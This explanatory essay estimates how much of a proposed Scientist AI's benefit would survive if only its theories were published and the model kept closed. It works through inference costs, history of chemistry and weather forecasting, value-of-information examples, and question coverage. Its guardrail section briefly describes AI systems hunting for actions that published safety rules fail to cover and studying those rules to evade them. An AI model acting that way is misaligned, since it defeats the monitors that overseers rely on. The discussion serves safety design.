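# How much of a Scientist AI's value could be delivered by publishing its theories and keeping the model closed

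## Formal arguments: how much computation separates a theory from an answer

A Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI system that would explain the world and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents, which take actions to achieve goals. It would write theories, meaning general explanations in words or mathematics, and answer questions by reasoning from them.

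A developer might judge such a system too dangerous to open. Opening it would mean publishing its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. The developer could still offer hosted access, which lets outsiders put questions to the model on the developer's own servers. A more cautious developer could keep the model closed, so that no outsider could query it, and publish only its theories. The retained share of such a theories-only release is the fraction of the benefit of hosted access that outsiders would still get. If hosted access would help doctors save 100 lives and the published theories alone would help them save 60, the retained share is 60%. Nobody has built a full Scientist AI, so the evidence about that share comes from formal arguments and from comparable cases.

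A Scientist AI has two parts. The world model writes theories and weighs them against the data, and the inference machine uses the weighted theories to compute a probability for the answer to a particular question. A theories-only release would publish what the world model produces and keep the inference machine closed, so readers would have to get from the theories to an answer some other way. How much they lose depends on how hard that is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, hold that describing how the world works is "much simpler" than answering questions about it.

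A large language model learns to answer questions by imitating an enormous quantity of human text. Under the Scientist AI proposal, the system would need real observations only to settle which theories are right, which should take far less data because good theories are short. Its inference machine could then practise on as many simulated cases as the developer's computers can generate. Publishing the theories would therefore pass on all the information in them, but none of the computation needed to get answers from them.

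The board game Go shows how much computation can separate a theory from an answer. Its world model is nine rules that fit on one page of code, and they are complete and certain. Yet computing perfect play is infeasible, and even strong computer play takes a large neural network such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. A theories-only release for Go would be the rule book, and reading that is not enough to make someone a strong player.

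Their example from physics is closer to what a Scientist AI might publish. The equations of quantum mechanics take very few bits to state, and in principle a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments would be enough to find them. Deriving the exact properties of a molecule from them is intractable, so researchers use computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks that need a lot of data.

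Bengio and colleagues do not prove that the pattern holds in general; they write that it "seems generally true and probably has an explanation". The two examples also suit the claim unusually well. Planetary motion suits it badly, because Newton's laws are short and astronomers could get answers from them by hand. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) cites the prediction of Neptune, a planet nobody had yet seen. Some subjects may also have no short theory. If nothing more compact fits the data, the proposed world model could, as a last resort, write out the parameters of a specialised predictor as its theory. Publishing that theory would mean publishing a long list of numbers, which would be easy to apply.

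### Thirty unobserved causes

Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass to explain how much computation inference takes. A theory gives the probability that the grass is wet if it has rained. The more usual question is whether it rained, given that the grass is wet. Answering it requires considering everything else that could have wet the grass, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler, and adding up the probabilities of all the combinations. If a theory names 30 causes, each present or absent, and nobody has observed any of them, the sum has 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) terms.

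A person computing one term a second would need 34 years. A laptop computing a billion terms a second needs about one second, so at this size the published theory is nearly as good as a hosted model for anyone who can write the program. But each additional cause doubles the number of terms, and with 60 causes the laptop needs 36 years. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more causes in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

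People usually ask backward questions like these. A theory in cause-and-effect form gives a direct answer only when someone supplies all the causes and asks for the effect, which people rarely do.

In the proposed design, developers would train a neural network on cases simulated from the theories until it could estimate the sum without adding up its terms. This approach, called amortised inference, does most of the computation once, during training, so each later answer needs little more. The older alternative, which draws random samples afresh for each question, can be very slow and inaccurate. A theories-only release withholds the trained network, so its users don't get the benefit of the computation done in training.

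### When several theories fit the data

The lawn example assumes that the reader has the one correct theory. A Scientist AI would instead keep a posterior over theories, which gives each competing theory a probability that rises with how well the theory fits the data and falls with its length. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. To answer a question, the ideal system would work out the answer under every theory and average the results, weighted by the posterior probabilities.

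Suppose there are two theories of how a treatment acts. Theory A has probability 0.6, and under it the risk of harm is 1%. Theory B has probability 0.4, and under it the risk is 30%. A reader who has only the leading theory will put the risk at 1%, but the probability-weighted average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%. A doctor who accepts risks of up to 5% would prescribe the treatment based on theory A and refuse based on the average. Bengio and colleagues want the system to average because they don't want it to bet arbitrarily on one plausible explanation of the data when another implies that an action is harmful.

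This is a strong objection to publishing only the winning theory, but a much weaker one to publishing theories in general. If the developer publishes both theories with their weights, the reader can work out the 12.6% risk with a pocket calculator. Even an incomplete list is useful if it includes the weights. Suppose the developer publishes theory A and its weight of 0.6 but leaves out theory B. The risk under the missing 0.4 could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the average lies between 0.6% and 40.6%. That range is wide, but it contains the correct figure, whereas theory A alone gives 1%. In general, if the published theories hold a share *m* of the total probability, the reader can narrow any probability to a range of width 1 − *m*. A list that covers 99% leaves an uncertainty of one percentage point, which is acceptable for most purposes but far too large for a harm that is tolerable only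 at one in ten thousand.

The list of theories might get very long, since ten unsettled points with two positions on each already give 1,024 combined theories. If only one or two of the points bear on a question, the reader can ignore the rest, but somebody has to know which ones matter. Bengio and colleagues call the full enumeration intractable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) avoid it by working question by question in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later and more formal version of the design. A trained component called the Explainer proposes a few statements that seem relevant, the main network estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over several such sets. In that version, a theory of the whole world is like a program that returns the mechanism behind whichever variable one asks about. A developer who wanted to publish from such a system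 would have to choose the questions first or publish software. The weights on the theories are also only as good as the evidence behind them, and a reader's own observations can shift them, which raises a separate problem about users' private data.

### Chemistry after Dirac

Theorists have been in the position of a reader who has a Scientist AI's theories but not the model before. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry were now completely known, and that the only difficulty lay in "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Sutcliffe and Woolley (2020), in *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?*, point out that Dirac had just argued that the one remaining gap, reconciling quantum mechanics with relativity, did not matter for ordinary chemical reactions. In the same passage he asked for approximate methods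 that would explain complex atoms "without too much computation".

Physicists had quantum mechanics long before they could compute what it implied for most molecules. They could solve its equation exactly for hydrogen, which has one electron, but for anything much larger the solution depends on the position of every electron and nucleus, and the problem becomes intractable. *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* (2025) puts the wait for practical methods at about four decades and gives density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of the position of each one, as the typical example. Sutcliffe and Woolley write that in the meantime chemists borrowed ideas from quantum mechanics quite quickly but used them only qualitatively. Quantitative work on molecules had to wait for computers that many people could use.

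*Physics in 100 Years* (2015) treats the computational difficulty as temporary. It argues that Dirac's claim looks better than ever, but that the boundary of "too much computation" has moved radically, and that calculation will increasingly replace experiment in the design of materials, catalysts and drugs. *An introduction to effective low-energy Hamiltonians in condensed matter physics and chemistry* (2009) argues that the equations will stay too complex to solve directly, because results in complexity theory give strong reasons to think that no efficient method can even approximate the exact form of density functional theory. Both papers can be right if exact answers stay out of reach while useful approximations keep spreading. A permanent limit would also matter less to a theories-only release than it seems to. The retained share compares readers with people who can query the hosted model,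 and a hardness result limits both groups equally, so the difference between them comes from the quality of their approximations.

The published laws may not have contained all of chemistry. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* calls the link between quantum mechanics and chemistry much weaker than that between Newton's mechanics and astronomy, and finds no case in which quantum mechanics alone predicted a new element. For some molecules, including pyramidal ones, chemists have to supply very complex boundary conditions before the equation yields anything. Sutcliffe and Woolley object that chemists distinguish the hydrogens in one part of a molecule from those in another, while in the physical description of an isolated collection of particles all hydrogens are alike. If they are right, publishing only the deepest theory would be a poor choice, and chemists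 would need the chemical theories too.

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to produce approximate theories too. Its computing power is finite, so it can judge how well a theory fits the data only as far as it can compute what the theory implies, and a theory that takes too much computation scores badly. It would favor quantum equations for very small systems, chemical rules for larger molecules and biological concepts for larger systems still, each cruder than the one before but requiring less computation. Part of the four-decade delay after 1929 was a wait for people to discover density functional theory, which is itself a theory. If a Scientist AI worked as described, it would publish approximations of that kind along with the fundamental equations. Readers would not have to wait for someone to think of the approximation, but they would still have to wait for computers powerful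 enough to use it.

### From Richardson's forecast to the ENIAC

Weather prediction also had a theory before anyone could compute forecasts from it. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007), a history by a meteorologist, dates the completion of the physical principles to the nineteenth century. Early in the twentieth, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed determining the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then calculating forward with the laws of motion. He listed seven variables and seven equations, though Lynch notes that he should have included an equation for water instead of the second law of thermodynamics. Bjerknes could not solve the equations numerically and suggested using charts instead.

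The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson did the arithmetic for a weather forecast by hand and published it in 1922. He calculated that surface pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but it had hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hectopascals, so the forecast was absurd, and it helped to discourage others from using the method.

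Richardson's error came from his starting data, not his theory. Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer with Richardson's grid, equations and starting data, and got a pressure change of 145.4 hectopascals. He then filtered the data to remove a false imbalance between the winds and the pressures, ran the same equations again, and got a change of less than one hectopascal. Richardson had also traced the error to the initial winds. A reader with a correct theory can still get a wildly wrong answer from bad inputs, and have no easy way to tell whether the theory or the inputs caused it.

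In 1950 a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney ran four 24-hour forecasts on the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep up with the weather. The first run took longer because the machine kept breaking down, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*. The forecasts got the large-scale features recognisably right, although WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting* describes the model as highly simplified.

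Twenty-eight years passed between Richardson's hand calculation and the computer forecast. Lynch names four advances from that period: a better understanding of the atmosphere, which allowed simpler equations; regular upper-air readings from balloon-borne instruments; stable numerical methods; and computers. Balloons and computers are equipment, and no published theory could have replaced them. The other two advances were theoretical. Charney worked out how to remove from the equations the fast waves that do not matter for weather, which allowed longer time steps and far less arithmetic. Three mathematicians in the 1920s had proved how long a time step may be for a given grid spacing, and Richardson's had been too long. A Scientist AI in 1922 might have published both results that year, but forecasting would still have had to wait for the equipment.

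Chemistry and weather forecasting resemble a theories-only release in that the full theory was public but its consequences took a lot of computation to derive. They differ in that no institution held a working inference machine that the public could not use, so neither history shows what people with access to one would have achieved in the same years.

### Usable information

To treat a published theory as giving readers every answer it implies is to assume what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means that whoever knows the premises knows every consequence. Standard formal logics of knowledge build in this assumption, and so does textbook probability, where an ideal reasoner is certain of every mathematical truth from the start. If it were true of people, anyone who had learned the axioms of arithmetic would already know whether each unproved conjecture about numbers follows from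 them, and nobody does. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues do not make this assumption about their own system. They call a statement deducible when the evidence settles it for certain, but they do not assume that the trained network will recognise the deducible statements, because establishing that a statement is deducible can take a lot of computation.

Ordinary information theory has the same defect. It counts everything a reader with unlimited computation could extract from a message, so an encrypted letter carries as much information as the plain text if the code can be broken by brute force. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that depends on the reader. It fixes the set of prediction methods the reader can run, then takes the difference between the best average score the reader can get with the message and the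 best without it. The score is logarithmic, which penalizes confident mistakes. If the set contains every possible method, the measure reduces to the standard one. With a limited set, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a letter does, which is impossible in the standard theory.

Applied to a theories-only release, the measure can define the retained share for a single kind of question. Consider yes/no questions that a theory settles completely but only after a very long calculation, and suppose that readers without help guess right half the time. The theory is worth one full bit per question to an unlimited reasoner and nothing to a reader who cannot do the calculation at all. If the hosted model answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its answers are worth 0.53 bits each. If a reader with the theory and a public model is right 75% of the time, with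 confidence to match, those answers are worth 0.19 bits each, and the retained share is 0.19/0.53, or about 36%.

Those accuracies are invented for illustration. The measure also treats all questions alike, though a bit of information about a drug's dose matters more than a bit about a quiz answer. But it does capture what readers lose when they can't compute a theory's answers themselves. Under the standard measure, a table of precomputed answers adds nothing to a theory that already implies them, but under this one the table may be worth more than the theory, at least to readers with little computing power of their own.

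### What readers can work out for themselves

The case for publication starts with the computation needed to find a theory, which the comparison so far has left out. A theory can be short to state and still very hard to discover. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where however far you walk, the highest peak may still be ahead. Publishing a theory spares everyone else that search, leaving only the computation needed to apply it.

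Applying a theory sometimes takes very little computation. In the example of wet grass with 30 possible causes, suppose the theory also states that each cause acts independently of the others. If each is present with probability 0.1 and, when present, wets the grass with probability 0.5, then each leaves the grass dry with probability 0.95, and the lawn stays dry with probability 0.95³⁰, about 21%. The probability that it rained, given wet grass, is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95²⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.95³⁰), or 11.3%. Independence reduces the calculation from a billion terms to about sixty multiplications. No such shortcut exists in general when causes interact, but a theory that states which causes do not interact provides part of the inference along with the description.

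Chemists had a theory of this kind half a century before Dirac's remark. In 1875 the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed that the four bonds of a carbon atom point to the corners of a tetrahedron. That alone lets a chemist work out by hand how many distinct forms a compound should have. If carbon's bonds lay flat, a molecule with two hydrogens and two atoms of another element around one carbon would have two forms, but chemists know only one. Sutcliffe and Woolley stress that this theory of structure owed nothing to the physics of its day, and count it among the most far-reaching steps in science.

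The design favours theories that take little computation to reason from, so it should find more theories like van 't Hoff's. But what counts as little depends on the developer's own inference machine, and a theory that is practical to use on a large cluster may be out of reach for a hospital or a small laboratory. A developer that intended to publish could repeat the selection with a lower limit on computation and publish the coarser theories it produces. These would be less accurate than the theories selected for the closed model, but more people could use them.

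Readers can also give a published theory to a public model and ask it their question. The model then has to identify which parts of the theory are relevant and work out what follows from them. A developer can help with both steps by publishing explanations as well as conclusions. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a proof sketch. A network can assign a higher probability to a conjecture when it is given a good sketch of the proof than when it is given only the statement. A published sketch would help anyone's network in the same way.

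Readers with a lot of computing power could also train their own inference machine, since nothing in the 2025 design requires the developer to do it. The world model learns from real data, but the inference machine can in principle train on simulations alone, much as AlphaGo's training games were generated from the rules of Go. Such a reader would pick a theory at random according to the published weights, simulate a case from it, hide some of the facts, and train a network to predict the hidden facts from the visible ones, repeating this many times. The network would learn to average over the theories without a separate step. In the treatment example, 60% of the simulated patients would come from theory A and 40% from theory B, and 12.6% of all the simulated patients would be harmed. Bengio and colleagues write that the accuracy of a network trained this way depends only on computing power,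 not on the supply of data.

Chemists already use a version of this. *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems* (2021) surveys methods that use quantum mechanics to generate data for training predictive models of molecules. The data come from approximations to the equations, so a network trained on them also learns the approximations' errors. The general method is less tested. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried neural methods for this kind of probabilistic inference at the scale of the largest current models, and that methods for generating theories have so far worked only on short theories in narrow domains.

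If the recipe works, it weakens the reason for keeping the model closed. The developer judged the model too dangerous to open, but a well-funded reader could rebuild a good part of it from the published theories, without the guardrail that the design uses to block harmful answers. So for a given theory, the more of the model's value publication retains, the weaker the protection tends to be.

### The lead of the withheld model

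How much of the closed model's value readers can recover with public models depends on how far those models trail it and on the kind of question. If the only way to answer a question is to add up every case, the lead matters little. A thousandfold advantage in computing power allows for only about ten more yes/no causes, and a question with 60 of them is out of reach for nearly everyone. The lead matters more when a good approximation exists and a network has to find it, as in Go, or when the hard part is recognizing which of many theories applies. In those cases, a stronger model may correctly answer questions that a weaker one gets wrong using the same theory.

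Weather forecasting gives a rough idea of how much a lag in methods matters when everyone shares the physics. The useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade since the ENIAC. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), a five-day forecast had become as good as a one-day forecast was in 1982. At that rate, a weather service working with ten-year-old methods would lose about one day of useful range. Better observations account for some of the gain, so models and computers contributed less than a day per decade. Forecasting is also a mature field with steady progress, and a lag could matter much more in a young one.

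Readers' lag behind the developer also shrinks if no new theories come out, because next year's public models will be able to derive more from a theory published this year. But the developer's model will have new theories by then, so readers may always be behind.

Keeping the model closed protects people only if it reasons from the published theories better than public models do in at least some sciences. Its lead could be large in pathogen design, for example, and small in soil science, where readers would then lose little. The share of value retained is likely to differ between sciences, and a single figure for the whole release would hide that.

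No full Scientist AI exists, so nobody can yet measure how much worse a public model would do with its theories than the Scientist AI itself. If one were built, its developer could measure this easily because it would have access to both systems. Before releasing anything, the developer could give the best public model the theories it planned to publish, ask both models the same few thousand questions, and compare their scores in each field.

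## Formal arguments: users' own data and the number of possible questions

Much of what people would want to ask a Scientist AI concerns one patient, one crop field or one machine, and a developer cannot publish answers about facts it has never seen. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the organisation Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the system, calls the system's central component a "queryable" network of theories. A user submits a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and gets the probability that it is true (0.05 in LawZero's example). If the developer released only the theories, readers would have to apply them to their own facts.

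### Facts the developer does not have

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise travel half empty. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may be decisive. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

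A theories-only release fits that advice, because it gives the general rules to the people who have the particular facts. But Hayek also thought that the man on the spot needs a little information from outside. When tin becomes scarce, the people who use it don't have to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. A published theory does the opposite, explaining the cause and leaving each reader to work out the effect on his own case. A tailored answer is closer to a price. Hayek's argument therefore supports leaving decisions to users, but they also make their own decisions under hosted access, with less to work out.

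Moving knowledge in either direction costs something. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information can be sticky because its owner cannot put it into words, as with a swimmer who doesn't know that he keeps some air in his lungs to stay afloat, or because the recipient lacks the background to use it. The economist David Teece examined 26 international technology transfers and found that passing on the know-how accounted for 19% of project costs on average and as much as 59%.

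Often nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. To diagnose them, engineers moved between the factory and their laboratory, two or three hours away by car, about twice per breakdown on average and up to seven times. Each fact was easy to bring back, but the engineers couldn't tell which ones they would need in the laboratory until they had worked on the problem in the factory.

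Hosted access makes this back and forth quick, although the model in the 2025 design keeps no memory between queries, so the user would have to resubmit the case with the new facts each time. A published theory can also shorten the search by listing the variables that matter. An engineer with a good theory of why the machines fail would know what to measure on the first visit.

Publication has an advantage when users rely on facts they can't put into words or may not disclose. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server could still apply a published theory on its own premises, and a farmer can combine a theory of soil with a feel for the land that he could never describe in a query. The hosted model has no such disadvantage when the facts already exist as a file, such as a DNA sequence, because they are very easy to send.

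Von Hippel also gives a reason for the developer to do the work of transferring its knowledge to users. If the same technical knowledge applies to *n* users' problems, while each user's own facts apply to only one, the total incentive to make the technical knowledge portable is *n* times as strong as any one user's incentive to package his facts. Makers of custom computer chips made this kind of transfer. Customers used to describe what they wanted, wait for an expensive prototype, find faults in it and start again. The manufacturers then put what they knew about their production process into design software, and customers used it to design the chips themselves.

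The chip makers' experience is only partly encouraging for a theories-only release, because they gave customers a program that applied the constraints and simulated the finished circuit. That is much closer to an inference machine than to a textbook on silicon. Von Hippel's later paper, *Economics of Product Development by Users*, also starts from the observation that people who solve more problems of one type get better at them, which is a reason to bring problems to a specialist such as a closed model. The paper argues, however, that the difficulty of moving local information is a reason to have users solve the problems themselves.

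### What a tailored answer is worth

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a choice, so information that would not change the choice is worth nothing. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* defines the expected value of perfect information as E[max payoff] − max E[payoff]. The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns the facts before picking the best action, and the second is the best average payoff for someone who must choose with only current information.

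Suppose a Scientist AI discovers a drug mechanism, and the published theory implies that the drug gives 70% of patients ten extra weeks of good health and takes fifteen weeks from the other 30%. A doctor who knows only these averages should treat everyone, for an average gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 weeks. A doctor who could tell the two groups apart would treat only the first, for an average gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7 weeks across all patients. Knowing which group each patient belongs to therefore adds an average of 4.5 weeks per patient.

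The theory determines how much of that requires a hosted model. If the harm comes from one slow liver enzyme, a blood test gives the doctor the full 7 weeks and the hosted model adds nothing. If the harm depends on twenty interacting measurements, a doctor working from the published theory might sort 80% of each group correctly, and the hosted model 95%. The table shows the calculations for these invented figures.

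| What the doctor has | Who gets the drug | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the theory nor the model | Nobody | 0 weeks |
| The theory, used only for its averages | Everyone | 2.5 weeks |
| The theory, applied to each patient | 80% of those it helps, 20% of those it harms | 4.7 weeks |
| Hosted access | 95% of those it helps, 5% of those it harms | 6.4 weeks |

The retained share is 4.7 ÷ 6.4, or about 73%. It would be lower if doctors had already been giving everyone the drug before the theory came out. Both gains would then be measured from a baseline of 2.5 weeks, and publication would retain 2.2 of the 3.9 additional weeks, or 56%. Publication therefore retains a larger share when the theory introduces something entirely new than when it refines existing practice.

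Health economists call the quantity in this example the expected value of individualized care. Basu and Meltzer (2007) introduced it in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* as the benefit that patients forgo when doctors choose the treatment with the best average outcome in the population instead of the best one for each patient. Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty In Precision Medicine* that doctors can treat subgroups differently only if they can identify who belongs to which. If identifying them requires a new test, neither a theory nor a hosted model can replace that test.

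A bad tailored answer can be worse than a general one. If the model sorted only 60% of each group correctly and the doctor followed it anyway, the average gain would be 2.4 weeks, slightly less than from treating everyone. *Understanding the value of individualized information* (Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) examines how the value of a personal risk estimate depends on the model's calibration (whether predicted risks match actual frequencies) and discrimination (whether it ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones). A Scientist AI aims at calibrated probabilities, but a reader who makes their own estimate from a published theory has no assurance that it is calibrated.

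*Individualized guidelines* (Eddy, Adler and colleagues, 2011) estimated how much tailored advice improves on a general rule for treating high blood pressure. It compared the American national guideline with recommendations calculated for each person. The national guideline relied largely on thresholds, such as treating a patient whose systolic pressure exceeds 140, while the individual recommendations took in many risk factors and treated them as continuous. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Individualized guidelines needed when one size does not fit most* reports that the tailored version could prevent as many heart attacks and strokes as the national guideline while reducing costs by 67% more. On those figures, the published guideline provided all of the health benefit and about 60% (1 ÷ 1.67) of the saving.

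These benefits are simulated, and according to *Standard Guidelines Compared with Individualized Guidelines* (NEJM, 2011), all its authors belonged to the project whose computer model produced the calculator. The comparison also understates what a developer could publish. A guideline is a theory cut down to a few rules that a busy doctor can remember. The calculator that did the tailoring was itself software, and a developer that published a blood pressure calculator along with its theory would give doctors individual figures without letting them query the large model.

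### Which questions a developer can answer in advance

A developer can also publish answers computed in advance. In the 2025 design, identical queries get the same answer, so until the developer retrains the model, a published answer is as good as a hosted one for anyone with exactly that question. This works when the developer can list the possible questions without knowing who will use the answers, and the list is short enough to work through.

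Changes to a protein show how quickly such a list grows. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each of which can be one of 20 kinds. A protein of 300 amino acids therefore has 300 × 19 = 5,700 possible single substitutions, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Google DeepMind published a list of this kind with the predictions of AlphaMissense, its model of single substitutions in human proteins. The same 300-amino-acid protein has about 16.2 million possible double substitutions (44,850 pairs of positions with 361 combinations at each), 30.6 billion triple substitutions and about 43 trillion quadruple ones.

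If the model took one second per answer, one machine could work through all the double substitutions in a single protein in about six months. A thousand machines would need nearly a year for the triples and about 1,400 years for the quadruples. Hosted access avoids this limit because the model only answers the questions people ask. A laboratory that wants to test 500 quadruple variants would get its answers in under ten minutes.

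The theory can shorten the list, though. If the effects of two substitutions add up, a reader can calculate their combined effect from the table of single substitutions, so only pairs that interact need their own entries. Suppose the theory shows that each position interacts with ten others. That leaves 1,500 pairs of positions and about 540,000 double substitutions, or 3% of the full list. Readers can answer far more questions with the theory and the table together than with either alone.

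Patients are harder to list than proteins. Forty yes-or-no facts about a person allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a real medical record holds many more facts, most of them not yes-or-no. If a theory shows that only five of these forty facts bear on a treatment, the table needs just 32 rows. But if everything in an illness interacts with everything else, no table can cover every patient, and those with unusual combinations of conditions will have no matching row.

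Nobody can list every free-form question in advance, because these questions can include text that hasn't been written yet, such as a research plan to be checked or an argument to be criticised.

### How much value lies in rare questions

A developer can deliver most of the value without answering every question in advance, provided that a few questions account for most of it. In a simple model, all possible questions are ranked by the total value people would get from hosted answers to them, and the question at rank *r* is worth *r*⁻ˢ times as much as the top one. The larger *s* is, the faster value falls with rank. At *s* = 1, the tenth question is worth a tenth as much as the first.

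Suppose there are a billion questions and the developer publishes answers to the top million. The published answers provide a share of the total value equal to the sum of *r*⁻ˢ over the first million ranks, divided by the sum over all billion.

| Exponent *s* | Share of value in the top million answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 24% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 1.2 | 96% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% |

The share of the value that published answers could deliver depends mostly on whether *s* is a little below or a little above 1. If *s* is well above 1, the developer could publish only a few thousand answers and lose little. If *s* is well below 1, the value lies in the many questions that hardly anyone asks, so a longer list barely helps. At *s* = 0.5, publishing ten times as many answers raises the share only from 3% to 10%. The share also depends on the total number of questions. If there are a hundred billion,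 the top million hold 56% of the value at *s* = 1 and 0.3% at *s* = 0.5.

The model assigns no value to unlisted questions, which understates the value of a release that includes theories. If readers could recover half the value of each unlisted question by reasoning from the theories, the retained share would be about 52% at *s* = 0.5 and 84% at *s* = 1. A table and a theory therefore each make up for some of what the other lacks, and the flatter the curve, the more the release's value depends on how well readers can use the theory.

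The developer could estimate *s* by comparing the value of questions at different ranks. The question at rank 100 should be worth 10 times as much as the one at rank 10,000 if *s* is 0.5, 100 times as much if *s* is 1, and 1,000 times as much if *s* is 1.5. The developer could also test coverage more directly, without fitting a curve. It would give a trial group hosted access for two months, publish answers to the most valuable questions from the first month, and measure what share of the second month's value those answers would have covered. A developer that had never let outsiders query the model would have to use a vetted group, or logs from a public model whose users may ask different things.

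How often people ask a question is a poor guide to how much its answer is worth. Textbooks and public models already tend to answer the most common questions well, so a hosted Scientist AI would add little to them. The answer to a question that one doctor asks once about a rare disease might be worth a great deal. Both effects spread value more evenly across questions than frequency, so a developer that estimated *s* from frequencies alone would overestimate how much value its table could deliver.

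The analyst also has to decide when two questions are the same. Suppose ten thousand people each submit a photograph of a mole and ask whether it is dangerous. Each wants to know about their own mole, so these are ten thousand different questions, each asked by one person. Counting them as one question would wrongly suggest that a published answer could serve them all. Any estimate of *s* that ignores the users' own data will be too high.

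The curve may also not follow a single exponent. It could fall steeply over the first thousand questions, which a trial measures well, and then flatten out over hundreds of millions more, few of which a trial would include. Testing the published list on later questions partly guards against this, because it measures the value the list missed, but a short trial will rarely include a question that comes up once a decade and matters enormously.

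### Guardrails

One of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues propose for a Scientist AI is as a guardrail, and nobody can list in advance the questions a guardrail must answer. It checks each action another AI system proposes before the action takes effect. In their procedure, the Scientist AI works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The patch may be a few minutes old, so no table published last year can have an entry for it.

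Guardrails also need a very large number of answers, since a thousand agents that each propose one action every ten seconds would propose 8.6 million a day. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio presented guardrails as the near-term use of the technology, because blocking a bad action requires only a prediction of the harm it could do.

Most of those actions are routine, such as opening a file or running a test, and published rules could deal with them. But a system trying to get around the rules will look for an action they don't cover, and publishing the rules lets it study them. Bengio and colleagues expect highly capable systems with conflicting goals to find convoluted readings of safety rules. They suggest that a guardrail could respond during an attack by generating new explanations and revising its estimate for that attack, which a published rule can't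 do.

Outsiders could build their own guardrail by giving the published theories to a public language model. The 2025 paper proposes a similar stopgap, in which developers further train existing models to briefly explain the risks they flag, but it calls such models "not perfectly reliable". Small differences in reliability matter more for a guardrail than in most uses because it has to work repeatedly. If a guardrail misses 1 harmful action in 1,000, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 independent attempts is about 10%, compared with 63% if it misses 1 in 100. A reader might therefore reproduce 99% of the closed model's accuracy and still lose most of the protection.

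Deciding whether to release an answer is a judgement of the same kind. LawZero describes a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Before answering, the system estimates how much giving the user the answer would raise the probability of harm, and it returns "no prediction" if the increase is too large. A developer that publishes a table can check each entry in the same way, but has to make a single decision for all possible readers. It would have to leave out an entry that a thousand hospitals could use safely if one poisoner could use it to cause harm, whereas a hosted system that knew who was asking could in principle answer the hospitals.

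A closed model can still serve as a guardrail for its developer's own agents, whether or not its theories are published, but not for anyone else's agents.

### Published theories as snapshots

Research is the other use that needs a stream of answers. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which scientists start with data, form several competing theories, run experiments to tell them apart, and add the results to the data. The Scientist AI would maintain the theories and propose the experiments, and people would carry them out. Publishing only the theories supports just one round of this cycle, because the published probabilities are out of date after the next experiments.

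To some extent, the hosted model is also a snapshot between training runs. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues train the system on a fixed set of data, and later observations enter only a larger set for a later run. But a user with hosted access can state new results in a question, and the system is meant to take them into account in its answer.

Readers of published theories can do a simple version of the same thing. In the earlier treatment example, theory A has a weight of 0.6 and predicts a 1% risk of harm, while theory B has a weight of 0.4 and predicts a 30% risk. Suppose a doctor has treated ten patients and none came to harm. That outcome has a probability of 90% under A and 3% under B. Multiplying these probabilities by the published weights and rescaling the results to add up to one raises theory A's weight to 0.98 and lowers the average risk from 12.6% to 1.6%. The doctor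 can do this on paper, without sharing the private data.

This calculation only shifts weight among the theories on the list. If eight of the ten patients had come to harm, it would put almost all the weight on theory B, even though under B eight or more would be harmed in only about one in 630 groups of ten. It would be more likely that both theories were wrong, and someone would have to think of a better one.

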